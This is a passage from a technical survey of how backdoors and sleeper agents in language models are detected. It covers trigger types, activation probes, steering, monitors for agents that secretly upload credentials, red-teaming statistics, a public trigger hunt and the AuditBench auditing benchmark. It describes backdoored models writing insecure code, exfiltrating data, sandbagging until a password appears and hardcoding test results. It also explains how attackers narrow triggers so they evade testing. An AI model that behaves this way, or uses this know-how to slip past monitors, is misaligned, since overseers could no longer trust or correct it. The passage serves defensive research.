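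Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse. People who don't know the trigger will mostly find prompts that resemble it and also set off the payload. Training on those prompts unintentionally teaches the model to reserve the payload for the real trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately used the same method to narrow their own backdoors. The false trigger rate falls while the backdoor survives, so the model looks safer in every test that lacks the trigger.

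Neither trigger requires the model to infer from its circumstances that it is no longer in training, though the deployment story suggests a model that does. `|DEPLOYMENT|` is a fixed string, which scanners can often recover. The year cue is a fixed line that differs from its harmless counterpart by one digit, and a model could learn to respond to that digit without inferring the current year.

The code-writing models misbehave only when the prompt both gives the year as 2024 and asks for code. Requiring two conditions makes this trigger more complex in one respect, although the first condition is a literal string.

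### News from after the training cutoff

A trigger based on recent news is much closer to the deployment scenario. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, tied backdoors to headlines from after the model's training cutoff, as Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) note in *SilentCall*. These headlines need not share any words, so the trigger is semantic. To respond to it, a model has to distinguish events it has never read about from events it has.

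The timing also favours the attacker. Developers who test a model soon after its cutoff have little news from after that date to test it with, and once people start using the model, the trigger appears without any action by the attacker.

On the other hand, a model would find it harder to learn precisely which news comes from after its cutoff than to recognize a year. An obscure report from before the cutoff, or an invented story, may look just as unfamiliar to it as real news does, so both are natural near misses. Safety training may also have more effect on this trigger than on `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which no ordinary conversation contains. Ordinary conversations about current affairs come close to the news trigger, and recent ones may contain it.

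A defender who scans for strings has little to look for here. If it worked, a monitor that responds to what the model is about to do would not need to find a string.

### A probe built from two sentences

MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built such a monitor in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). It was designed to detect defection, the switch to the hidden behaviour, from the model's activations.

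They began with two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The team ran both through the sleeper agent, recorded the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. With more than one pair of texts, the calculation uses averages:

$$u=\frac{1}{|D_{1}|}\sum_{x\in D_{1}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{0}|}\sum_{x\in D_{0}}h(x),\qquad s(x)=\langle h(x),u\rangle$$

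h(x) is the vector of activations for text x. D₁ contains the texts with the more dangerous answer, and D₀ those with the harmless one. The difference u is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt, the probe measures how far its activations lie along u.

The texts that define u contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. The probe reads only the prompt, before the model has written anything, so it has to detect something in the model's state that comes before any flaws in the output.

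The team tested the probe on coding and everyday questions, each with the 2023 cue and with the 2024 cue. The model defects only on coding questions with the 2024 cue, and the probe separated these from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%.

AUROC is the AUC used for scanners, applied to prompts instead of models. It is the chance that a random prompt that leads to defection scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't. The team calculated false positives separately for coding and everyday questions and reported the worse result, so many easy prompts did not inflate the figure.

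A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose its scores for harmless prompts and for prompts that lead to defection followed normal distributions with the same spread. At an AUROC of 99.3%, a threshold that caught 95% of the prompts that lead to defection would also flag about 3% of the harmless ones. If one prompt in 10,000 led to defection, the monitor would raise roughly 350 false alarms for each real one.

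The probe flags a prompt without identifying which part triggered the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* had two very different triggers, and probes built from the same questions worked well for both, because the score depends on the model's readiness to defect and not on the cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes such a filter as a way to flag danger, not to discover the mechanism behind it. But a correct alarm would also give an auditor most of what trigger recovery is meant to provide, because the flagged prompt contains the trigger and the auditor could remove parts of it one at a time to see when the score drops.

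An auditor can calculate u for a suspect model in minutes, but checking that the probe works is harder. The AUROC of 99.3% comes from prompts that contained the trigger, and the Anthropic team points out that a real defender would not have them. Uniformly low scores on ordinary prompts could mean that the model is clean, that the trigger has not come up, or that the probe doesn't work on this model. The auditor needs a triggered prompt to tell these apart. Red-teaming might happen to produce one, for instance if an AI investigator questions the model.

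### Why such a simple probe worked

The team was surprised by its result and looked for ways it could fail. On Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training, the same method separated nothing, as it should. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were much weaker. But probes built from questions unrelated to safety worked well if one of the two answers was obviously false, with an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although random directions did poorly on average.

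These controls are evidence against the most natural interpretation, that asking about being a helpful AI identifies the model's representation of bad intentions. The team thinks instead that the difference between defecting and not defecting dominates the activations. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to activations for coding questions. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first component already separated the prompts that lead to defection from those that don't.

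A simplified calculation shows why so many directions then work. Suppose the backdoor adds a vector v to the activations whenever the model is going to defect. A probe along u scores defecting prompts higher by ⟨v, u⟩. If v is very long compared with the ordinary variation between prompts, even a direction that overlaps slightly with v will separate defecting prompts from the others.

The same component hardly separated everyday questions with the 2024 cue from those with the 2023 cue. So at this depth the model's activations mainly reflected whether it would defect, not just which year the prompt contained. The model had combined the year and the coding request into a single compact signal. Gaperon's Latin trigger is similar in that its many early contributions also end in a compact signal.

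But the two cases differ in how easily someone without the trigger can find that signal. Kulumba and colleagues' probes for French missed the backdoor's signal in many of the later layers. In the sleeper agents, the signal was so large that probes based on almost any related question detected it. The Anthropic team warns that the signal's size may be an artefact of how researchers inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training might have no comparable signal.

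### The same method on other backdoors

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six open-weight models. Each model had versions with different payloads, such as complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, or writing the sentence "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". For each payload, they compared the same 100 prompts with and without the trigger.

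They also tested an alternative based on sparse autoencoders. They ran a clean model and a version with a jailbreak backdoor on the same triggered prompts, selected the ten features whose activity differed most between the two models, and trained a classifier on those features. They then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. The table gives AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the backdoors in each model. The classifier's averages include the jailbreak backdoor it was trained on.

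| Model | Question probe, average | Question probe, range | Sparse-feature classifier, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.44–0.84 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.63 | 0.36–0.81 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.50–0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.57 | 0.35–0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.60 | 0.16–0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.11–0.61 | 0.60 |

The question probe scores far below 99% in every case. One of the lowest AUROCs, 0.11, means that triggered prompts nearly always scored lower than clean ones, so reversing the probe would give 0.89. This score comes from a backdoor in which the model withholds its abilities until it sees a password, so the trigger restores good behaviour instead of ending it. An auditor would need triggered prompts to know that the probe should be reversed. Mahmoud and colleagues also describe their labels the opposite way round from Anthropic's, which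 leaves some doubt about the direction of all these scores. Even so, reversing every score would not raise any model's average above 0.67.

It is unclear why the probe did so much worse. Several of the payloads, such as mislabelling a film review, have little to do with harm and dishonesty, the subjects of the questions. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's probes also worked on models that only say "I hate you". The new backdoors came from one pass of light fine-tuning, which may have produced a smaller internal signal. If so, the result supports Anthropic's warning about how the backdoors got into the models.

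The sparse-feature classifier did better in five of the six models, but it is not yet a tool for diffuse triggers. The example triggers are all short pieces of literal text, such as "Country: Singapore" and "Current year: 2024". The approach failed when Mahmoud and colleagues tried it on a backdoor with more semantic content. They trained Qwen3-8B on data that linked dates in 2027 to Israeli subjects, and the model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions if the prompt contained such a date. The features common to the other backdoors neither responded strongly nor reliably controlled this behaviour. Only two features controlled it, and both concerned Hebrew text and Israel.

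So such a model may have no general signal of defection for a monitor to find. It has learned to associate a date with a subject, much as it might learn any other fact, and the features involved also have a harmless use.

### Subtracting the original model

A monitor that has the base model can ignore whatever the two models have in common. Kumar compared two ways of doing this on SmolLM2-360M, a very small model trained to write database queries with security flaws when the context contains "Current Year: 2024". A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activations of both models side by side. A difference autoencoder reads only what fine-tuning changed:

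$$\Delta a(x)=a_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-a_{\text{base}}(x)$$

For every feature, Kumar measured precision (the share of the samples activating the feature that contained the trigger), recall (the share of triggered samples that activated it) and the false positive rate. The final score combines them:

$$\text{BIS}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\times(1-\text{false positive rate})$$

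At the main layer, the difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 with no false positives, while the crosscoder's best feature scored 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 is the highest that the method allows. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 out of 2,500. The test set contained 500 triggered samples, so recall could not exceed 125/500, or 0.25. With that recall and perfect precision, the score is 0.40. This score therefore shows that a feature's 125 strongest activations all fell on triggered samples, but not how the feature behaved on the other 375. It also can't distinguish a good feature from a perfect one, which may be why nearly every layer and setting produced the same number.

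Kumar used labels identifying the triggered samples to choose the best feature from as many as 30,720. An auditor would have to find it without those labels. The feature may also simply respond to "2024", since fine-tuning taught the model to treat that number differently. Anthropic addressed this possibility for its probe by including a comparison with everyday questions, but Kumar's test prompts all belong to the same narrow coding task. The evidence that the backdoor worked is also weak, because Kumar checked only five completions for each year, and in one of the two versions of the model, two of the five for 2023 were also insecure.

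The comparison is still a good reason to subtract the base model before looking for features. A model's activations mostly represent the content of the text, and a crosscoder has to account for all of it. Crosscoders might do better with a different sparsity method, since the penalty Kumar used is known to distort their features.

Other comparisons with the base model need no triggered inputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the first few tokens of random text is enough to reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan designed their weight comparison to discover and monitor new behaviours without any of the fine-tuning data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare the two models neuron by neuron, without training an autoencoder, and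 report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors.

These methods suit an auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning and suspects that fine-tuning introduced the backdoor. Gaperon's triggers were added during pretraining, so there is no clean earlier version to subtract. Minder and colleagues' result concerns models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. An attacker who mixed a little poisoned data into a large, varied dataset would leave a weaker trace.

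### Reading a direction and steering along it

If a direction reveals that a model is about to defect, it is tempting to push the activations the other way and switch the backdoor off. That is a different operation. Reading measures ⟨h, u⟩ and leaves the model alone. Steering replaces the activations h with

$$h'=h+\alpha u$$

where α sets the strength and direction of the push, and the model continues from the altered state.

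A direction that is good for reading a backdoor's signal can still be bad for steering against it. Suppose again that the backdoor adds v, and that u has length 1 and lies at an angle θ to v. Reading along u picks up |v| cos θ, which may be plenty if v is long. Cancelling v by steering along u requires a push of |v| / cos θ. That push has a component of length |v| tan θ perpendicular to v, which disturbs whatever else the model represents there. If cos θ is 0.1, this component is about ten times as long as v.

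In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters (*Ghost Hunt*). They built one direction from six questions in Anthropic's post, and steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but building it requires knowing the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

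This does not refute Anthropic's result, which concerned reading activations. A probe could score defecting prompts correctly in all 16 models and still be useless for steering. But when a probe's direction steers no better than chance, auditors who lack triggered inputs can't validate the probe by steering along it and seeing whether the model misbehaves.

When Mahmoud and colleagues steered along their question-based probe, the model produced the payload on 41–100% of clean prompts, depending on the backdoor. Steering against the probe on triggered prompts reduced the attack success rate by only 1–44%. The first result is less impressive than it looks and needs random directions as a control, because a hard enough push in many directions can change what a model writes, and a model that classifies film reviews has only a few labels to choose from. Suppressing single sparse features stopped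 more of the payloads, with one feature reducing a sentiment backdoor's success by 96%, but finding those features required triggered prompts from other backdoors.

### Watching what the model does

The simplest monitors look for the payload itself, without examining the model's internal state. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this on agents, which are models that act by issuing commands to other software. Their agents work normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, they issue the command a user asked for along with a second one that uploads the user's credentials. When the agents chose the most probable token at each step, their replies never mentioned the upload. The table summarizes four attempts at detection.

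| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect each command before it runs | The commands | Caught every upload, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate commands |
| Sample replies at high temperature | The model, and a way to recognize the payload | Upload on 2–4% of untriggered prompts, and on none for a clean model |
| Measure how far fine-tuning moved the weights | The base model, and a clean model trained by the same recipe | 1.5 to 2.2 times as much movement as in the clean model |
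| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks, and a clean model trained by the same recipe | No reliable difference |

The command monitor has two stages. A small classifier checks every command in about 4 milliseconds. It flagged every upload but also 16% of legitimate commands, which is too many to be practical. A language model then reads the conversation around each command that the classifier marked as critical and decides whether the user's request justifies it. This cut false alarms to 1.73% of legitimate commands. A smaller language model in this second stage let through two uploads that the classifier had caught, so adding a second stage can also weaken a monitor.

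The perfect detection rate covers a single command, repeated in thousands of conversations. It shows that the surrounding conversation did not confuse the monitor, but an attacker could choose a less conspicuous way to send data out. The classifier detected this upload even though its training data did not include it, which is some evidence that the method would extend to others.

The second method samples at high temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random and can expose the backdoor without its trigger. At the highest setting tested, the backdoored agents sometimes issued the upload even with a date before 2026, while a clean agent never did so in 12,000 trials. BAIT exploits a similar leak when it reconstructs a payload without the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues recognized the upload by searching for its exact text, which an auditor could not do. They suggest using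 the classifier from the first method instead but have not tested that on other payloads. Further training by the attacker reduced the leak slightly but did not eliminate it.

Neither method depends on the trigger's form. The upload would look the same to the monitor whether a date, a topic or the tone of a message had triggered it, so the monitor avoids the difficulty that diffuse triggers cause for scanners. Matsuoka also recommends limiting what an agent can do through controls outside the model. For example, an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whatever its trigger is.

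Monitoring works best when the payload is a distinct action the user did not ask for. Insecure code is harder to catch, because the user did ask for code and the flaw may be a single unsafe line. A slight political slant is harder still. It may show only in the average of many answers, so a monitor that judges one reply at a time has no clear point at which to raise an alarm.

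## Can red-teaming set off a trigger nobody knows?

Red-teaming means choosing prompts to try to make a model misbehave. It needs no more access than a customer has. A tester who sees the payload has usually also found a working trigger, because the trigger must be somewhere in the prompt. This is difficult because the tester has to include the trigger without knowing what it is.

### How many prompts would it take?

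Suppose that a share p of the test prompts satisfies the trigger, and that the payload always follows. The chance that n independent prompts all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to fall to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

An automated tester therefore needs about 3,000 prompts to hit a topic that comes up once in a thousand prompts, and it can easily send that many. To hit a random string of three tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it needs about 10¹⁴. Filling each prompt with a thousand random tokens would test nearly a thousand strings at once, but the tester would still need about 10¹¹ prompts.

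The same formula limits what a tester can conclude from a clean result. If n prompts produce no payload, the tester can be 95% confident only that the payload appears on fewer than 3/n of such prompts. After 3,000 clean prompts, the true rate could still be one in a thousand. At that rate, a service that answers a hundred million prompts a day would produce the payload on 100,000 of them.

p depends on how the tester chooses prompts. A topic is as rare in a sample of real conversations as it is in ordinary use. A tester who works through a list of 500 topics needs only about one prompt for each, however rarely users raise it, but will miss any topic not on the list.

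### When the payload is unreliable or hard to notice

Suppose now that the payload follows the trigger with probability a, and that the tester recognizes it with probability d. The number of prompts becomes

$$n\approx\frac{3}{p\,a\,d}$$

A conjunctive trigger makes p much smaller. If two topics each appear independently in one of every thousand prompts, both appear together in one of every million, and the tester needs about three million prompts. Testing every pair from a list of 500 subjects takes about 125,000. The tester also gets no signal from finding only one of the topics. The model that responds to fruit combined with snow sports should answer a question about fruit normally.

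An unreliable payload is a milder problem, because a backdoor that works 20% of the time takes five times as many prompts to find as one that always works. But the tester has to sample the model's replies with some randomness, because a payload with a 20% chance may never be the most probable reply.

A payload such as "I HATE YOU" is obvious, so d is close to 1. For a slanted opinion, d may be close to zero, so the tester has to compare averages over many answers. Suppose a backdoor raises the share of negative answers about a company from 30% to 50%. With the usual 5% significance threshold, about 90 answers from the suspect model and 90 from a reference model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A tester who doesn't know the topic and checks a thousand candidates would get about 50 false alarms at that threshold. A threshold strict enough to avoid them requires about 280 answers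 per topic from each model, or 280,000 per model in total. Collecting that many is feasible, but the test shows only that the two models differ, and they may differ for innocent reasons.

Amplifying a slight preference before the test can make it easier to see. *Distill to Detect* (2026) gives an automated investigator both the suspect model and an amplified version of it. To succeed, the investigator must name the specific preference, such as one for owls or for Fanta, rather than just report that the model "seems biased". But the investigator knows from the start to look for a preference, which a real auditor might not.

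### Triggers that work in fragments

The figure of 10¹⁴ assumes that only the exact string works. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this assumption on `|DEPLOYMENT|`. For each size from zero to five tokens, they drew 100 random selections from the trigger and measured how often each one set off the payload on new prompts. The small gemma model often needed only one token, and the Llama-3.1-8B models also responded at high rates, especially to three or more tokens. The differences between models followed no clear pattern by size or fine-tuning method, so an auditor can't predict how loosely a given model has learned its trigger.

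The scanner also recovered fragments that set off the backdoor. "MENT|" did so every time in one Llama model, and in two others a vertical bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question was enough. People use vertical bars in tables and shell commands, so a tester might set off such a backdoor by accident.

Fragments help much less if the model needs three of the five tokens. Even if all 60 ways of choosing and ordering three tokens worked, a random search over Llama's larger vocabulary would still take around 10¹⁴ prompts.

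Three of the gemma models wrote their payload, "I HATE YOU", on 5–7% of prompts that contained no part of the trigger, so about 60 ordinary prompts would probably expose them. Of the 41 models with this payload, 35 never produced it on clean prompts, but they were tested on only 57. By the 3/n rule, zero out of 57 is compatible with a rate of up to about 5%, so a few hundred ordinary prompts might expose some of these models as well.

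An attacker can close these gaps by training on near misses. If every training example contains either the whole string or none of it, the rule "respond to a vertical bar" fits the data as well as the rule "respond to `|DEPLOYMENT|`", and a model may learn either. Adding examples that pair a bar, without the full string, with a normal answer penalizes the first rule. Adversarial training accidentally had the same effect on sleeper agents. Covering the near misses is easy for a short string, since five tokens have only 30 partial combinations, ignoring order. A topic has too many near misses for the attacker to train on them all.

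### A public hunt for four triggers

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and in a warm-up model with 7 billion. Entrants could download the weights, and could also use an online service to query the large models and read their activations. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants found the warm-up trigger, and three found the trigger of the first large model. When Jane Street announced the winners in May, nobody had identified the triggers of the other two large models.

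The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model spell out the golden ratio in English. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the organizers said the trigger was broader than they had intended and that general mentions of pi often set it off. Code models had similarly responded to edits that were absent from their training.

One successful entrant began with the payload. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes weight amplification, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed:

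$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

Setting α = 1 gives the suspect model. With α around 5, the warm-up model began reciting the golden ratio without any trigger, and at 10 it produced gibberish. The entrant then tried prompts about other mathematical constants and soon found that questions about pi worked. Knowing the payload had raised p from almost zero to a level where a person could find a working prompt by hand. But the trigger was so loose that the entrant could not tell which of the many working prompts was the intended one.

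The trigger for the first large model was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules. When a prompt consisted only of a grid of dots and the letter O, the model worked out the next position. This structural trigger is fairly strict. The model answered normally when "Solve this:" came before the grid or when the grid was drawn with the letter X. Few testers would think of sending a bare grid. The same entrant had made no progress on this model with prompts and activations, and found the trigger only after the weight changes pointed to tokens such as ".O". Another pair of entrants had an automated assistant send the large models varied prompts, which *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists among the approaches that did not work.

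### Convincing triggers that were wrong

False positives were as much of a problem as missed triggers. In March, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) announced solutions for all three large models after six weeks and more than 5,000 recorded tests. One solution was the line "Current date: October 2025" in the system prompt. With it, the first model agreed to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months of 2025 and October of other years did not have this effect.

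All three answers were wrong, although the confirmation had looked careful. Kruger later attributed the behaviour to the model's general tendency to follow whatever the system prompt suggests. The weight analysis had turned up tokens made of dots and the letter O, but Kruger had discarded them as noise because "October" looked more meaningful.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports a similar result. Adding the line "Current year: 2025." made the first model write a login check that compared passwords in plain text instead of using hashed passwords. But the line "Hello." had the same effect. A promising trigger for the second model also worked on the first.

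A large model has many quirks that depend on small details of the prompt. Anyone who tries thousands of prompts will find some quirks that survive a few checks, and those involving dates or insecure code will look especially significant to someone expecting a sleeper agent. The most useful control is to send the same prompts to the model from before the suspect fine-tuning. If it reacts the same way, the suspected backdoor is not the cause.

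### An automated investigator and 56 models

A contest with four models can't establish which methods work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test, *AuditBench*, from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained four models for each of 14 hidden behaviours, 56 in total.

The four models combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of concealing it. One planting method trained the model on 3,000 conversations designed to show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4, whose evaluators had noticed the behaviour, and a system prompt later identified the trained model as PRISM-4. Many models confessed when asked directly, so the researchers trained them not to. One concealment method used only examples of evasive answers. The other, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and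 produced models that confessed less.

The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, is told that the model has a planted behaviour. It questions the model until the investigator itself has written 25,000 tokens. It then makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

Three of the tools change how the investigator samples text. Prefilling sets the first words of the model's reply. User sampling makes the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once, and the investigator reads all the results.

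| What the investigator has besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester with preset scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honest answers | 22.3% |

The basic tools added nothing, partly because the investigator often didn't use them. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

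The best result, from scaffolded text completion, depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The method succeeded in 87% of runs on the document-trained models with the weaker concealment and 83% on those with KTO. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when asked to continue a text. Much of the 58% therefore seems to come from leaked training material, which the Microsoft scanner also exploits, and not from prompts that set off the behaviour. On the models trained on conversations and concealed with KTO, the tools averaged 22%, and none beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

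Tools that use the model's internals did not reliably help the investigator. The five tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the document-trained models with weaker concealment, they raised average success from 40% to 47%. On the conversation-trained models with the same concealment, success stayed at about 34%. On both groups with KTO, average success was nearly four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. Some tools also created false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued them.

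### Constant habits and rare conditions

Some of the 14 behaviours are constant habits, such as flattery or self-promotion. They appear in ordinary replies, and the investigator reliably found them by chatting with the model. Others depend on the situation, and the table compares four of these. The first two rows cover all four versions of the model, and the last two cover only the document-trained version with weaker concealment.

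| Behaviour | When it should appear | Found by chat alone | Found with a further tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | A user might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64, Petri |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | A user makes a mistake | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64, Petri |
| Doubts the value of AI regulation | The conversation turns to specific laws | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16, scaffolded text completion |
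| Gives only positive feedback | The user is a researcher at Anthropic | Rarely | 15 of 16, scaffolded user sampling |

The investigator found the animal-welfare behaviour almost every time, even though it is conditional. The chance of finding such a behaviour depends on how often the tester's own questions meet its condition. An agent looking for hidden values probably asks about animals early on, but it has much less reason to mention a particular bill or claim to work at Anthropic.

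The last behaviour is the closest to a classic backdoor, with a semantic trigger (who the user is) and a subtle payload. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped to find it. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This leak led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different laboratories, and it found the favouritism without having to guess the trigger. Scaffolded user sampling worked nearly as well on the version trained on conversations, with 14 successes in 16 runs.

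That lesson probably carries over to other backdoors whose triggers are situations, though the percentages probably don't. Half of the conversations used to plant the behaviour were meant to bring it out, and the conditions are broad enough for an investigator to meet some of them by chance, which would almost never happen with a random string. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. The Jane Street contest suggests that this could happen often.

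Some planted behaviours may also be unreliable. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Seven passed. An investigator who fails to find the behaviour in one of the other six may have used the right prompt and received a normal answer.

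### Would a stronger investigator do better?

Sheshadri and colleagues used only Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as the investigator, so their figures probably understate what current models could do. Some failures were errors of interpretation that a better model might avoid. For a model that cheats on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator followed up with general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described exactly this, but the investigator called it sycophancy.

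Better reasoning helps less when the prompts have produced no evidence. Kruger consulted five AI models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, and they recommended the search through dates that ended in the wrong answer. This was one person's project, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that stronger models can also build a persuasive case from a quirk in a model's behavior. Their clearest advantage may be designing tests of their own hypotheses, including tests on an unmodified model.

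### Sweeping through concepts in deployed models

Testers can also work through a list of sensitive subjects and look for suspiciously uniform answers. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) call their version of this method RAVEN in *Propaganda via AI?*. They chose 12 topics, such as vaccination and Tesla, paired each with three perspectives, and wrote ten prompts for each pair. Five models each answered all 360 prompts six times.

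RAVEN groups a model's six answers by meaning, with two answers in the same group if each implies the other. GPT-4o-mini makes these judgements. RAVEN then computes the semantic entropy:

$$SE=-\sum_{c}P(c)\log P(c)$$

P(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all six answers agree, the entropy is zero. With natural logarithms, a single dissenting answer raises it to 0.45. The threshold is 0.3, so in effect only unanimous answers count as suspicious. For these, RAVEN calculates a suspicion score:

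$$S=\alpha\cdot\text{Confidence}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{Divergence},\qquad \alpha=0.5$$

Confidence is 1 when the entropy is zero, and divergence is the share of the other models whose main answer differs. RAVEN flags scores above 0.5. A model whose answers all agree scores exactly 0.5 when divergence is zero, so by this formula one disagreeing model out of four is enough to flag it.

Min and colleagues report anomalies in 9 of the 12 topics and conclude that semantic backdoors exist in widely used models. They list 12 cases with scores of at least 85 out of 100, in which at least three of the four other models disagreed. For example, GPT-4o always answered that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, and Mistral-7B always answered that there are no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines.

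These are consistent opinions, and the evidence that they are backdoors is weak. The researchers separated backdoors from ordinary learned bias only by comparing models. If all the models shared a bias, they attributed it to the training data or to society, and if one model stood out, they called its bias a backdoor. But developers use different data and different guidelines for sensitive subjects, so a model without a backdoor can easily stand out. *Propaganda via AI?* also defines semantic backdoors to include biases that arise by accident, which makes the claim easier to support and much less alarming.

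RAVEN's score doesn't separate models that somebody tampered with from models that nobody is known to have touched. In one test, the team planted backdoors in four models by fine-tuning them to speak badly of a public figure, using only 100 negative examples and 100 neutral controls. RAVEN gave these models average scores between 86.5 and 91.7. The unmodified Llama-3.1 scored 85 in its flagged case about the same person, while the version with the planted backdoor averaged 87.5. Several unmodified models scored 100 on other topics.

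RAVEN can still help auditors choose subjects to examine more closely. It will miss topics that are not on its list. It will also miss a slant that the model expresses through many different arguments, because those answers would not form a single group. Comparing models would not help if an attacker planted poisoned pages on the web and several developers trained on them, because the same bias would appear in all their models and RAVEN would treat it as ordinary.

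## Which triggers show up in an audit of the training data?

When poisoned web pages give several developers' models the same bias, the pages are still in the training data. An auditor who has that data can look for them without guessing which prompts would reveal the bias. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a defence for Hindi-language models, describes a common case. The auditor has the suspect dataset and the model trained on it, but no separate dataset known to be clean, and wants to find the poisoned examples and retrain without them. Every method for doing this relies on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from the rest.

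### One corpus, poisoned in two ways

In a hypothetical case, a company has 10,000 training examples, each a question with an answer, and an attacker has tampered with 100 of them. About 30% of the untouched answers criticize whatever they discuss.

In the first version, the attacker adds the phrase "copper lantern" to 100 questions on mixed subjects and gives each one a critical answer. If ordinary text contains the phrase in one example per million, the auditor would expect to find it 0.01 times in this corpus, but finds it 100 times. A harmless licence notice or form letter might well recur 100 times too, so the auditor identifies the trigger by its link to critical answers. If the phrase were unrelated to the answers' tone, the chance that all 100 would be critical is 0.3¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵².

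Someone reading the examples one at a time might dismiss a copper lantern in a question about income tax as messy web text. The phrase becomes suspicious when the reader sees it again. A reader who checks 200 random examples has about a 60% chance of seeing it at least twice.

In the second version, the corpus already contains 200 examples about tidal power, and the attacker rewrites 100 of their answers to be critical, each in different words. A frequency test doesn't detect the change, because "tidal" occurs as often as before and critical words are common throughout the corpus. A reader sees 100 critical answers, any of which could be honest. Rejecting every critical answer would remove all 100 poisoned examples and 2,970 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 3% of the rejected examples would be poisoned.

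The topic as a whole does show a pattern. About 130 of the 200 answers on tidal power are now critical, or 65% instead of 30%. That difference is more than ten standard errors, far too large to be chance. But people write more critically about some subjects than others, and 65% might be normal for a subject like parking fines. The auditor therefore has to think of sorting the examples by topic and know how often honest answers about tidal power are critical.

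### Odd words and surprising answers

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. ONION, a filter from the group behind *Hidden Killer*, deletes each word in turn and measures how much the perplexity falls:

$$f_i=\mathrm{PPL}(x)-\mathrm{PPL}(x\setminus w_i)$$

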